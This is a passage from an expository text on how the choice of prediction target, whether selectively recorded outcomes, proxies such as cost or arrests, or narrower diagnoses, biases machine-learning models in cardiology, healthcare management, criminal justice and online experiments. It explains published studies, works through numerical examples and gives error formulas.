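| Target in training | Revascularisation, catheterised patients (AUC) | Cardiac events, untested patients (AUC) | Death, untested patients (AUC) |
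|---|---|---|---|
| Revascularisation (three models) | 0.740–0.770 | 0.381–0.478 | 0.387–0.442 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 | 0.523 |
| OMI | 0.636 | 0.709 | 0.682 |
| STEMI | 0.638 | 0.693 | 0.676 |
| NSTEMI | 0.626 | 0.680 | 0.654 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 | 0.332 |

When the researchers divided the untested patients into ten equal groups by OMI score, 2.7% of the lowest group and 30.5% of the highest had a cardiac event. With the unstable angina score, the pattern was reversed, and 34.3% of the lowest group had an event compared with 5.7% of the highest. With the broad syndrome score, events were common at both ends of the scale and rarer in the middle, which explains the near-chance AUC of 0.517. Schubert and colleagues think that this last model learned both real signs of heart attacks and a misleading pattern from patients whom doctors had tested despite unremarkable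 ECGs.

### How well the evidence supports the explanation

The OMI and STEMI models had an advantage because these conditions usually leave a trace on the ECG. More complete records do not explain the success of these narrower targets, because untested patients lack a confirmed diagnosis for them too. The Chongqing patients were also a highly selected group, since about half of their ECGs came from people with the syndrome. By contrast, 1.1% of the emergency ECGs that Gustafsson and colleagues collected in Sweden came from visits with a heart attack.

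The narrower targets did not look better in the usual test either. Among catheterised American patients, models trained on them had AUCs of only 0.626 to 0.638 for revascularisation, well below the models trained on that outcome. That comparison is a little unfair, because the revascularisation models had learned from the same hospital's patients. But the broad Chongqing model did not have that advantage, and it also did better, at 0.687. It was slightly ahead in Chongqing too, with an AUC of 0.648 for the syndrome, against 0.603 to 0.614 for the models trained on kinds of heart attack. A team that compared these models only on tested patients would therefore have chosen the broad target, even though its scores give almost no information about the risk of untested patients.

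The result for unstable angina is weaker evidence than it appears. In the Chongqing data, no ECG was labelled as both unstable angina and a heart attack, so the unstable angina model was trained with 2,135 heart attack ECGs as negative cases, 23% of all its negatives. A model trained this way tends to give low scores to ECGs that look like heart attacks, and would probably do so even if doctors chose patients for testing at random. Even within the tested groups, the model ranked patients worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.462 for the broad syndrome in Chongqing and 0.402 for cardiac events among catheterised Americans.

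The broad model is a better test of the theory because its positive cases included heart attacks. Unstable angina made up 70% of them, the same share of hidden disease as in the main simulation. The broad model's AUC for cardiac events fell from 0.573 among catheterised patients to 0.517 among untested ones, while the OMI model's rose from 0.633 to 0.709. This pattern fits the theory, although the broad model's drop is modest.

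The NSTEMI model transferred almost as well as the STEMI model, probably because most NSTEMIs leave signs on the ECG, even if they lack the pattern that defines a STEMI. That explanation would fit the theory. NSTEMI can occur with a normal ECG, and Schubert and colleagues list it with unstable angina as a condition that may be harder to infer from one. But according to Zhang and Shen, only about 1% to 8% of patients with confirmed NSTEMI or unstable angina have a completely normal first ECG. The Swedish model of Gustafsson and colleagues reached an AUC of at least 0.87 for heart attacks without a complete blockage, and at least 0.95 for OMI.

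Recoverability is therefore a matter of degree, and a disease's medical definition is a poor guide to it. In Chongqing, the NSTEMI model's AUC for its own target was 0.737, between those of the STEMI and unstable angina models, and the three ranked in the same order by how well they transferred. But designers can't rely on such figures alone, because selective testing can make hidden disease look predictable among the patients tested. This effect may explain part of the unstable angina model's apparent accuracy. Designers also need an independent reason to think that the disease affects the input, such as knowledge of how a blocked artery changes the heart's electrical activity.

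The most serious doubt is about using later cardiac events to judge the models. Untested patients died within 30 days of 4.6% of visits, close to the 5.4% for catheterised patients. Deaths made up 36% of the cardiac events among untested patients, compared with 11% among catheterised patients. Many of the untested patients who died may have had cancer, infections or other illnesses unrelated to their coronary arteries.

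General frailty could then produce much of the same pattern. Doctors may avoid invasive treatment for very frail patients, so a model trained to predict revascularisation could learn to recognise people who are fit enough for it. Frail patients would get low scores and die more often, so the ranking would look reversed even if the model was good at finding treatable blockages. An OMI model, in turn, may predict deaths partly because very ill people often have abnormal ECGs.

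Schubert and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cardiac events with raised troponin, and the results were similar. The OMI model's AUC was 0.712 and the unstable angina model's was 0.307, though one of the three revascularisation models was close to chance, at 0.497. These results make frailty a less complete explanation but don't rule it out, because troponin also rises in sepsis, kidney failure and blood clots in the lungs. The researchers acknowledge that the events are an imperfect substitute for missed disease. The results show that the OMI model can pick out untested patients at higher risk, but not how many of them had a blocked artery.

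The choice of patients used to train a model also matters. The American College of Cardiology's *AI Model Shows High Accuracy in Heart Attack Detection* (2025) describes another ECG model that predicts revascularisation. Antonius Büscher of University Hospital Münster and colleagues trained it on almost 145,000 emergency visits instead of only on catheterised patients. Its AUC for revascularisation was 0.91 at the American centre that supplied the training data and 0.81 at a German centre. At the German centre, its AUC for heart attacks caused by ruptured plaque in an artery was 0.85.

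A hospital knows whether it revascularised each of its emergency patients, including those it never catheterised, so training on all of them avoids the reversal that comes from training only on tested patients. But a patient whose blockage nobody found counts as a negative case, so the model is scored on predicting doctors' decisions as well as disease. In the German data, Büscher's team found patients whose heart attacks doctors had initially missed and whom the model would have flagged hours earlier. These cases suggest that the model learned more than doctors' habits, but they do not show how many others it would miss.

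### The same problem in mammograms

Schubert and colleagues expect a similar problem in breast cancer screening. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, often appears on a mammogram as tiny specks of calcium. Invasive lobular carcinoma, which begins in the milk-producing glands, can be invisible on a mammogram, so doctors may find it only through other scans or because a woman notices a change. A model trained on biopsy-confirmed cancers would learn from both kinds. It might then associate some normal-looking mammograms with cancer, because the women who had a biopsy despite a normal mammogram had the biopsy for some other reason.

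Lobular cancers make up 15% of breast cancers, according to *Breast Radiologists’ Perceptions on the Detection and Management of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma*. The review *Lobular Breast Cancer* reports that mammograms detect 57% to 81% of lobular cancers, compared with a typical range of 63% to 98% for breast cancer in general.

Cancers that mammograms don't show can still enter a hospital's data when patients seek care for symptoms. Swithenbank, Lowes and colleagues (2019), in the conference abstracts *British Society of Breast Radiology*, examined 766 invasive cancers diagnosed in 2013 and 2014 at a hospital in Gateshead, in northern England. Mammograms had failed to show 9 of the 110 lobular cancers and 30 of the 656 ductal ones. Of these 39 women, 37 had come to the hospital's clinic for patients with symptoms. A model given only mammograms would have no information about those symptoms.

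These invisible cancers made up 5% of the total, far below the 35% to 40% at which the simulated ranking reversed. That threshold depends on the simulation's settings, but a full reversal seems unlikely in mammography. It is more plausible that a model would overrate some normal-looking mammograms. Schubert and colleagues suggest that designers of image-only models choose cancers with clear signs on the image as the prediction target or, if they want to predict breast cancer more broadly, give the model the clinical information that led doctors to investigate.

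## What a fully recorded target can leave out

A designer can avoid selective labels by predicting something that is recorded for everyone. A health insurer may not know which of its members are ill, but it knows what it paid for each of them. One widely used American algorithm predicts these payments about equally well for Black and White patients, but it is a poor guide to which patients are ill.

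### Spending as a stand-in for illness

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to help choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Health systems and insurers apply such algorithms to about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

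Ideally, a programme would enrol the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can directly observe who they are, so health systems assume they are the sickest patients, and the algorithm's manufacturer used spending as a proxy for sickness. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked primary care doctors to consider the others in the top 45%.

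In records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, the scores matched later costs well in both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the cutoff for automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

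The scores differ from illness in this way because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Comparing average costs would not have revealed this, because Black patients had more illnesses and so cost more on average, $8,442 against $7,540.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several explanations for the lower spending. All of these patients had insurance, but poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work. Black patients may also trust doctors less, or receive worse treatment from them. In one randomised trial, Black patients assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

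To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it. They stopped when the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual number of conditions, which an algorithm would have to predict, so a real model would probably close only part of this gap.

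### Three targets for the same patients

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

| Target in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
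|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, so a team that compared them on total cost would have chosen the model trained on total cost. But the top group from the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for almost as much avoidable cost and had nearly twice the share of Black patients.

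Avoidable cost seems a better target than total cost, even for an insurer that cares only about money. The programmes exist partly to save money, which is a reason to predict cost, and the Society of Actuaries used cost to measure accuracy when it compared ten of the most widely used algorithms. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, the programmes don't reduce every kind of cost. They mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put patients in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

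Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health in each band, 26.9% would have been Black.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

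The count of chronic conditions was a better target than cost, but it was less completely recorded. The insurer's records correctly show no cost for someone who never sees a doctor, but that person may have undiagnosed diabetes, so the count is itself a selective label. Black patients in the study had 4.3 outpatient visits a year, against 4.9 for White patients, so they probably had fewer chances to be diagnosed. If so, the true difference in illness was even larger than the recorded one.

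Poor access to care distorts both targets, but it probably distorts spending more. A condition counts once a doctor has recorded it, however little treatment follows, while spending falls with every missed appointment or operation. This is a reason to prefer recorded conditions, but the table cannot prove that they are the better target, because it compares the models on recorded conditions and costs, not on true illness.

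### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Researchers call this kind of mismatch *label bias*. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses the term for a target whose relationship to the outcome differs between groups. When the outcome helps to cause the target, as illness helps to cause spending, one way to check for label bias is to test whether the target still depends on group among people with the same outcome. Spending fails this check because equally ill Black and White patients have different costs.

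When a model predicts badly for some group, programmers often add information about the group or train a separate model for it. Mhasawade and colleagues point out that this can make decisions less fair when the target is biased. If two groups are equally ill but less money is spent on one of them, a model that uses group membership can learn to give that group lower scores. This makes the model better at predicting spending but worse at ranking patients by illness.

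The same thing can happen with any input. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove a condition under which leaving an input out gives better predictions of the true outcome. Let *Y* be the outcome of interest, *T* the target, *X* the inputs the model already has and *Z* the input that a programmer is thinking of adding. The two possible scores are

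*S*<sub>simple</sub> = E[*T* | *X*] and *S*<sub>complex</sub> = E[*T* | *X*, *Z*].

The theorem concerns *covariance*, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. If Cov(*S*<sub>complex</sub>, *Y* | *X*) ≤ 0, then

E[(*S*<sub>simple</sub> − *Y*)²] ≤ E[(*S*<sub>complex</sub> − *Y*)²].

Suppose that, among people with the same *X*, those with higher complex scores do not tend to have higher values of the true outcome. Then the simple score's average squared error is no higher than the complex score's.

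The proof expands the squared error of a score *S* into E[*Y*²] + E[*S*²] − 2E[*SY*]. The first term is the same for both scores. Adding an input can make scores vary more, so the second term rises or stays the same. The extra variation reduces the error only if it correlates with the true outcome strongly enough for the last term to outweigh the rise in the second. Under the theorem's condition, that correlation is zero or negative.

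Programmers can apply a simpler version when the complex score is linear in *Z*, meaning that among people with the same *X*, each extra unit of *Z* changes the score by the same amount. They should then leave *Z* out if, among people with the same *X*, it is positively related to the target and negatively related to the outcome, or the reverse.

Adding *Z* does harm when its covariances with the target and the outcome have opposite signs, but it can also do harm when the signs match, if *Z* is strongly related to the target and only weakly related to the outcome. In this linear case, expanding the squared error shows that, for people with a given *X*, adding *Z* helps only if the two covariances have the same sign and its covariance with the outcome is more than half as large as its covariance with the target.

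None of this applies if the target differs from the outcome only by random noise unrelated to the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra inputs never increase the expected error in that case.

### Arrests and offences

The main example is a court that wants to know who will commit another offence but has records only of arrests. Police catch a larger share of offenders in areas they patrol heavily, so the same arrest record suggests fewer offences there than elsewhere.

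Suppose, for example, that a heavily policed neighbourhood and a lightly policed one each have 500 frequent and 500 occasional offenders. In the heavily policed neighbourhood, frequent offenders have an 80% chance of being arrested in a given year and occasional offenders have a 40% chance. In the lightly policed one, the chances are 30% and 10%. Nobody's offending habits change from year to year.

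| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent offenders arrested last year | 400 | 150 |
| Occasional offenders arrested last year | 200 | 50 |
| Frequent offenders among those arrested | 67% | 75% |
| Chance that someone arrested last year is arrested again | 67% | 25% |

Among people with an arrest last year, those in the heavily policed neighbourhood are more likely to be arrested again but less likely to be frequent offenders than those in the other neighbourhood. A model that uses the neighbourhood as an input gives the first group a score of 67% and the second 25%, while a model without it gives everyone in both groups 56%. The first model predicts arrests better, with an average squared error of 0.21 against 0.25. But if the court uses the scores to judge who is a frequent offender, the first model does worse, with an error of 0.28 against 0.23.

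The example assumes that both neighbourhoods have the same mix of offenders. If people in the heavily policed one really offended much more, the neighbourhood would be useful information. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explored this in a simulation by varying β, the strength of the link between neighbourhood and behaviour. With the other links set to 0.4, the neighbourhood's relationships with arrest and with behaviour have opposite signs only while β is below about 0.09. But the simple model predicts behaviour better until β reaches about 0.38, because a weak relationship of the right sign is not enough to make the neighbourhood useful.

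The researchers also used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county from 2013 to 2019. Both models predicted rearrest from a person's age and number of past arrests, and the more complex one also used whether the latest arrest was in a heavily policed area. The researchers had no record of true offending, so they simulated it under different assumptions about the effect of neighbourhood. The simple model was better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. The complex model was better when they were more likely to reoffend by a large enough margin. The arrest data cannot show which assumption is right, so a court has to rely on other evidence about how policing works, such as surveys that ask people about their own offences.

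In healthcare, the researchers could check the result against a better measure than cost. They used a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' health-cost data, which that team had released to protect patients' privacy. They compared two models that predicted future cost. The complex one used 150 inputs, including demographic details and past spending, and the simple one used only the 128 that described current health. The simple model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and it selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

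An insurer that has only cost data might get a fairer and more useful ranking by removing past costs from the inputs, even though they help predict future costs. But it would need at least a small sample of health outcomes to confirm this, because the model that includes past costs would score better on a test of cost prediction.

### Death as a stand-in for needing palliative care

A stand-in can work well even when it looks crude. *Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning* (Avati, Jung and colleagues, 2017) describes a Stanford project to find hospital patients who needed palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness and to help patients decide what treatment they want. The paper cites estimates that 7% to 8% of admitted patients need this care and that fewer than half of those receive it.

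The obvious target would have been past referrals to palliative care, but hospital records contained few of them. *Improving Palliative Care Using Patient Level Prediction* (2017), a set of slides from the health-data network OHDSI, shows that only 3.55% of 131,006 deceased Stanford patients had a palliative care code on file, and only 105 (0.08%) had one at least six months before death. Past referrals would also have reflected doctors' judgment, and studies have found that doctors tend to overestimate how long patients will live. A model trained on referrals could have learned to miss patients who went unreferred because their doctors were too optimistic.

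The team instead predicted death between three and twelve months later. Less than three months leaves too little time to arrange care. Deaths more than a year away are harder to predict, and the palliative care team has more urgent cases.

Even death was not fully recorded, because a patient who stops visiting a hospital may have died elsewhere, moved away or recovered. Avati and colleagues therefore counted people as survivors only if they had visited the hospital at least a year after the prediction date. They also required a year of earlier records. These rules and the time limits on death left 221,284 of about two million patients, and people who rarely visit the hospital are probably under-represented among them.

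The model's AUC was 0.93 overall and 0.87 for admitted patients. At a cutoff where 90% of flagged patients had died within the year, the model flagged 34% of all those who died. To check the target, palliative care specialists read the charts of 50 randomly chosen flagged patients. They judged all 50 suitable for referral, including any who survived the year.

But the specialists reviewed only patients with high scores, so they could not tell how many patients with low scores also needed palliative care. Someone with severe symptoms who is likely to live for several years would be easy to miss.

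Death has one advantage over spending as a prediction target. Patients whom doctors neglect cost less, so a model that predicts spending makes them look healthier. Neglect does not make patients less likely to die, and may make them more likely to, so a model that predicts death is less likely to pass over them for this reason.

Stanford kept death within a year as the target. In Stanford Medicine's *How AI can improve end of life care* (2018), the palliative care doctor Stephanie Harman said that the model would ideally find patients "who are sicker than we realize" and give doctors a reason to bring up future care. *Can ACP Models Support Better EOL Care* (2022) describes a later Stanford model with the same target, which flagged patients whose risk was above 25%. By then, the hospital was using predictions to prompt advance care planning, in which patients discuss the treatment they would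 want if they became sicker. Stanford Medicine's *HIMSS Davies Award Case Study* (2023) reports improvements in care, but credits a wider system of software, procedures and staff that included AI.

Care may not change even when a model finds the right patients. *Machine Learning for Targeted ACP in Cancer Patients* (2024) describes a similar programme for cancer patients at Duke University's hospital. Doctors recorded many more conversations about future care after a model began to identify patients at high risk of death, but the programme made no difference to hospice referrals, intensive care admissions, readmissions or length of stay. The conversations may have helped patients in ways these measures don't capture. However, patients at high risk of death are not necessarily likely to benefit from a conversation, just as the sickest patients do not necessarily benefit most from a care management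 programme.

Evidence from real use remains limited. In 2025, *Responsible AI in Action*, which describes another mortality model for palliative care, reported that interest in such tools had surged but few good ones had been pilot-tested.

### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

Sometimes the most convenient target is an expert's opinion. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis from an X-ray, and a hospital can get a grade for any X-ray on file. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how much pain patients reported (*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, 2021).

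A model trained on grades learns to reproduce the grading system. If that system leaves out a kind of painful damage, the model's predictions will too, and patients with that damage will look healthier than they feel. A model trained on reported pain can learn to recognise such damage. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite this study as evidence that training on the true outcome, where possible, can make predictions more accurate and reduce racial inequality.

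In the heart data, the broad target did worse than the narrower ones because doctors chose whom to test. Pain is also a broad target, since it depends on more than what shows on an X-ray, but researchers can ask every patient who has an X-ray about it.

Patients may describe the same pain differently, and if these differences are systematic between groups, reported pain is also a biased target. But for a doctor deciding whom to treat for pain, reported pain still seems closer to the outcome of interest than a grade of how the joint looks.

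### How accuracy scores influence the choice of target

Experts sometimes reject an accurate model because it predicts the wrong thing. The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County used a tool that predicted whether the authorities would later place a child in foster care and whether someone would report the family again. According to *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2025), hotline workers objected that these events come long after serious harm has begun. They wanted to find children in immediate danger, and rejected the tool when its predictions conflicted with that priority.

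Guo and colleagues tested whether software could steer people towards such targets. They gave 20 participants with some training in machine learning the answers to a survey of college students during the COVID-19 pandemic. In separate tasks, the participants defined one target for whether the pandemic had harmed a student's academic performance and another for whether it had harmed their social and emotional life. They built each target by combining answers to some of the survey's 52 outcome questions, such as whether the student's work had got worse.

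Participants used two versions of the software for up to 15 minutes each. In the "relevance first" version, they chose questions from a list and then saw how accurately a model could predict the resulting target. In the "performance first" version, the software suggested changes to the current target and ranked them by accuracy. In both versions, participants were told to keep the target relevant and, if possible, make it more predictable.

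| Average result | Relevance first | Performance first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model (F1 score, from 0 to 1) | 0.737 | 0.773 |
| Share of relevant topics that the target covered | 57.4% | 44.8% |
| Ease of reaching a satisfactory target (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 5.3 |

Participants who saw accuracy first chose targets that were easier to predict but covered less of what the targets were supposed to measure. They also found the task easier and were more satisfied with the result. When they chose questions themselves, they pursued accuracy for about the first five changes, then gave some of it up to make the target more relevant. They did not make this correction when they were shown the accuracy ranking.

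The evidence for a loss of relevance is modest. Guo and colleagues measured relevance in four ways. All four scores were lower with the accuracy ranking, but only topic coverage differed significantly. The measures also relied on participants' own judgments of which questions mattered.

In a larger study under the same title, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) gave 48 participants a simpler version of the task, with 55 possible targets. The researchers picked the survey questions so that more relevant targets tended to be harder to predict. Some participants got no recommendations and could only test how well a model predicted each target they tried. They started with relevant targets but gradually moved towards more predictable ones, and their final choices were about as poor as those of people who saw an accuracy ranking. Fast feedback on accuracy seems to be enough to cause this shift.

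When the software also displayed an estimate of relevance, participants chose more relevant targets but lost some predictive accuracy. The software calculated the estimate by using a language model to compare the target's wording with the stated goal. Participants described their final choice as moderately relevant whichever version they used, so those who had drifted from the goal did not seem to notice. Most data scientists know their subject better than these students knew theirs, and may be less influenced by an accuracy score, but they also rarely have a relevance score to consider alongside it.

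## Weighing the two errors against each other

A model can learn the wrong rate for some cases whether it is trained on a selectively recorded outcome or on a narrower target. A designer can compare the two errors by writing each as a difference from the true rate.

### The two errors in symbols

Take all the cases that look the same to the model, with input *x*. Let *r*(*x*) be the share of them that have the outcome, and *s*(*x*) the share whose outcome someone recorded. Let *r*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) and *r*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) be the outcome rates among the recorded and unrecorded cases. The true rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by the share of cases in each group:

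*r*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) *r*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + [1 − *s*(*x*)] *r*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)

A model trained on enough recorded cases learns *r*<sub>1</sub>(*x*). Subtracting the true rate gives the selection bias:

*r*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) − *r*(*x*) = [1 − *s*(*x*)] × [*r*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) − *r*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)]

Selection bias is therefore the unrecorded share times the difference between the outcome rates of recorded and unrecorded cases. It is zero if every case is recorded, or if the two rates are equal, as they are under ignorability. The formula also requires overlap, because *r*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) is undefined if no cases with input *x* were recorded.

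Now suppose the designer trains the model on a narrower target that is known for every case and has rate *t*(*x*). It learns *t*(*x*), so its error is the target gap, *t*(*x*) − *r*(*x*).

If a narrower target is also recorded selectively, as the heart attack diagnoses were, it has both errors, and they add together. Schubert and colleagues say that switching to those diagnoses helped because tested and untested patients with the same ECG differ less in their rates of these heart attacks than in their rates of the whole syndrome.

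### The clinic example continued

In the earlier clinic example, doctors tested only the 100 patients in group A who had a certain symptom. Half of them were ill, compared with 2% of the 900 untested patients. The selection bias is 0.9 × (50% − 2%), or 43.2 percentage points, which is the difference between the recorded rate of 50% and the true rate of 6.8%. Group B has no selection bias because doctors tested everyone in it.

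Suppose the clinic also gives every patient a routine blood test that detects one severe form of the illness, and finds it in 1% of group A and 15% of group B. A model trained on these results would understate the illness rate by 5.8 points in group A and 5 points in group B. The groups are the same size, so the mean squared error is the average of the two squared errors. It is (0.058² + 0.05²) / 2, or about 0.003, for a model that predicts the severe form, and 0.432² / 2, or about 0.093, for one that predicts the recorded illness.

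| Rate that the model learns | Group A | Group B | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True illness rate | 6.8% | 20% | 0 |
| Illness among tested patients | 50% | 20% | 0.093 |
| Severe form, known for everyone | 1% | 15% | 0.003 |
| Illness among tested patients, with wider testing | 7.3% | 20% | 0.00001 |

In the last row, doctors also test a random 90% of the patients in group A without the symptom. The unrecorded share falls to 9%, the selection bias falls to about half a point, and the illness itself becomes by far the better target. The illness is already the better target once doctors test more than about 32% of the patients without the symptom, and the recorded illness rates put the groups in the right order once doctors test about 19%.

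### Errors that preserve or reverse a ranking

Let *e*(*x*) be the error in the model's score for input *x*. The model ranks a safer case *x*<sub>L</sub> above a riskier case *x*<sub>H</sub> whenever

*e*(*x*<sub>L</sub>) − *e*(*x*<sub>H</sub>) > *r*(*x*<sub>H</sub>) − *r*(*x*<sub>L</sub>).

An error that is the same for every case can't change the order, because it cancels out when two cases are compared. In the clinic, the selection bias differs between the groups by 43.2 points and the true rates differ by 13.2, so the model trained on tested patients reverses the ranking. The target gap differs by 0.8 points, so a model that predicts the severe form ranks the groups correctly. The order also stays the same if the target captures the same fraction of the outcome in every kind of case, because multiplying every score by the same fraction doesn't change their order.

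The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. For the severe form, the average error is −5.4 points and each group's error is within 0.4 points of it, so more than 99% of the mean squared error comes from the average error, which both groups share. This shared error doesn't change whom the clinic tests first, but with a fixed threshold of 5% it would wrongly exclude group A, which has a score of 1% and a true risk of 6.8%.

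### When true outcomes are scarce

The figures so far assume unlimited data. If a model estimates a rate *p* from *n* randomly drawn cases, its expected squared error is the squared bias plus a sampling variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Sampling error is largest relative to the rate when the outcome is rare. With 1,000 cases, the typical sampling error is about a tenth of the rate if the rate is 10%, but as large as the rate itself if the rate is 0.1%.

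In group A, the typical sampling error from 100 tests is 5 points, much smaller than the bias of 43.2 points. If the clinic had chosen patients at random, there would be no selection bias, and 38 tests in each group would be enough to make the illness a better target than the severe form. This model has only two rates to learn, but if it had to learn a separate rate for each of 100 similar groups, the clinic would need about 3,800 tests in total.

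Bastani (2018), in *Predicting with Proxies*, analyses this trade-off for a model with many inputs. The true outcome and the stand-in are both weighted sums of the same *d* inputs, plus random noise, but the weights differ. Bastani measures a model's error by adding up the absolute errors in its weights. For an ordinary regression trained on *n* true outcomes, the expected error in the worst case is at least

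*d* √(2σ² / π*n*),

where σ is the amount of noise in the true outcome. For a regression trained on *n*<sub>p</sub> stand-in outcomes with noise σ<sub>p</sub>, it is at least the larger of

½ Δ and *d* √(σ<sub>p</sub>² / 2π*n*<sub>p</sub>),

where Δ is the sum of the absolute differences between the true weights and the stand-in's weights. More stand-in data reduces the second term but not the first.

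In the simplest case, the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, and stand-in data is unlimited. The expected error is then exactly *d* √(2σ² / π*n*) with the true outcomes and Δ with the stand-in, so the stand-in is better as long as *n* is below 2*d*²σ² / πΔ². With 100 inputs, σ = 1 and Δ = 1, the designer would need about 6,400 true outcomes before they became the better choice. Doubling the number of inputs, with Δ unchanged, would quadruple that number. The calculation assumes that the true outcomes are free of selection bias, so it applies when records are scarce but not when they are selective.

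Bastani applied this to hotel searches on the travel site Expedia, where bookings are about ten times rarer than clicks. The data covered over 2.2 million search results, enough to train an accurate model on bookings without using clicks as a stand-in, so Bastani drew samples of 10,000 to study what happens when data are scarce. In the full data, the target gap came mostly from price, which discouraged booking much more than clicking, while the other weights were nearly the same. A site that ranked hotels by predicted clicks would therefore recommend hotels that were too expensive, and collecting more clicks would not correct this.

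A stand-in can also be the right outcome measured in a different population. In Bastani's second example, a healthcare provider with records for 301 patients could use a diabetes model trained on 980 patients elsewhere. Doctors diagnosed diabetes at similar rates in both groups. But 4.6% of the outside patients had a recorded diagnosis of impaired fasting glucose, an early warning sign, compared with 0.6% of the provider's own. A physician suggested that the provider's doctors were less willing to ask patients to fast for the test. As a result, an impaired fasting glucose diagnosis is a strong predictor of diabetes in the outside data but not in the provider's own.

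### Early measures in company experiments

Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, quantifies the same trade-off in randomised experiments. For example, a company may want to know how a change affects purchases that take weeks to appear, while website visits appear within days. The experiments estimate an average effect rather than predict each person's outcome, so the results apply to prediction only by analogy.

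Chen simulated experiments with 10,000 users and a true effect of 0.15, with outcomes known for a random subset. The simplest method used only those outcomes. A second method, the *surrogate index*, predicted everyone's outcome from the early measure and compared the predictions for the treatment and control groups. A third, PPI++, made similar predictions but used the known outcomes to correct them. The table shows each method's typical error (root mean squared error).

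| Share of outcomes known | Known outcomes only | Surrogate index | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.142 | 0.026 | 0.093 |
| 20% | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.051 |
| 50% | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.038 |

The surrogate index has a large advantage here because the simulated change affects the outcome only through the early measure. With 20% of outcomes known, Chen then let part of the effect bypass that measure. When a fifth of the effect did so, the surrogate index still had the smallest typical error, at 0.044, compared with 0.051 for PPI++ and 0.070 for using the known outcomes alone. When two fifths did, the surrogate index's error rose to 0.102, while the other two errors stayed almost the same. These figures imply that the surrogate index loses its advantage over PPI++ when about 23% of the effect bypasses the early measure, and over using the known outcomes alone at about 30%.

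A designer who needs a reliable margin of error should give up the stand-in sooner. The surrogate index's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 68% of the time when a fifth of the effect bypassed the early measure, and 2% of the time when two fifths did.

### Why measuring the gap takes true outcomes

Data on a narrower target can't reveal its target gap. If the clinic's blood tests find the severe form in 1% of group A and 15% of group B, the true illness rates could be 6.8% in A and 20% in B, or 40% in A and 16% in B. Ranking the groups by the severe form would be correct in the first case and incorrect in the second. The clinic knows only that the illness is at least as common as its severe form.

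Selective records don't settle the matter either, because nobody measured the illness rate among the untested. If the clinic compared the blood tests with the recorded illness rate, it would estimate the target gap in group A at 49 points, when it is really 5.8. Bastani notes that reducing a stand-in model's error below its bias requires some true outcomes, however much stand-in data there is. Those outcomes must come from representative cases or from a selection process the designer can correct for.

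Even a representative sample may be too small to reveal a harmful gap. Chen tested a check that warns the company when the surrogate index and PPI++ differ by more than chance would explain. With 10,000 users, the check usually missed the problem when between 9% and 37% of the effect bypassed the early measure, even though this was enough to push the coverage of the surrogate index's 95% intervals below 90%. With 100,000 users, this range moved to between 3% and 16%. A larger sample makes smaller gaps detectable, but it also narrows the confidence intervals, so smaller gaps are enough to make them miss the true effect too often.

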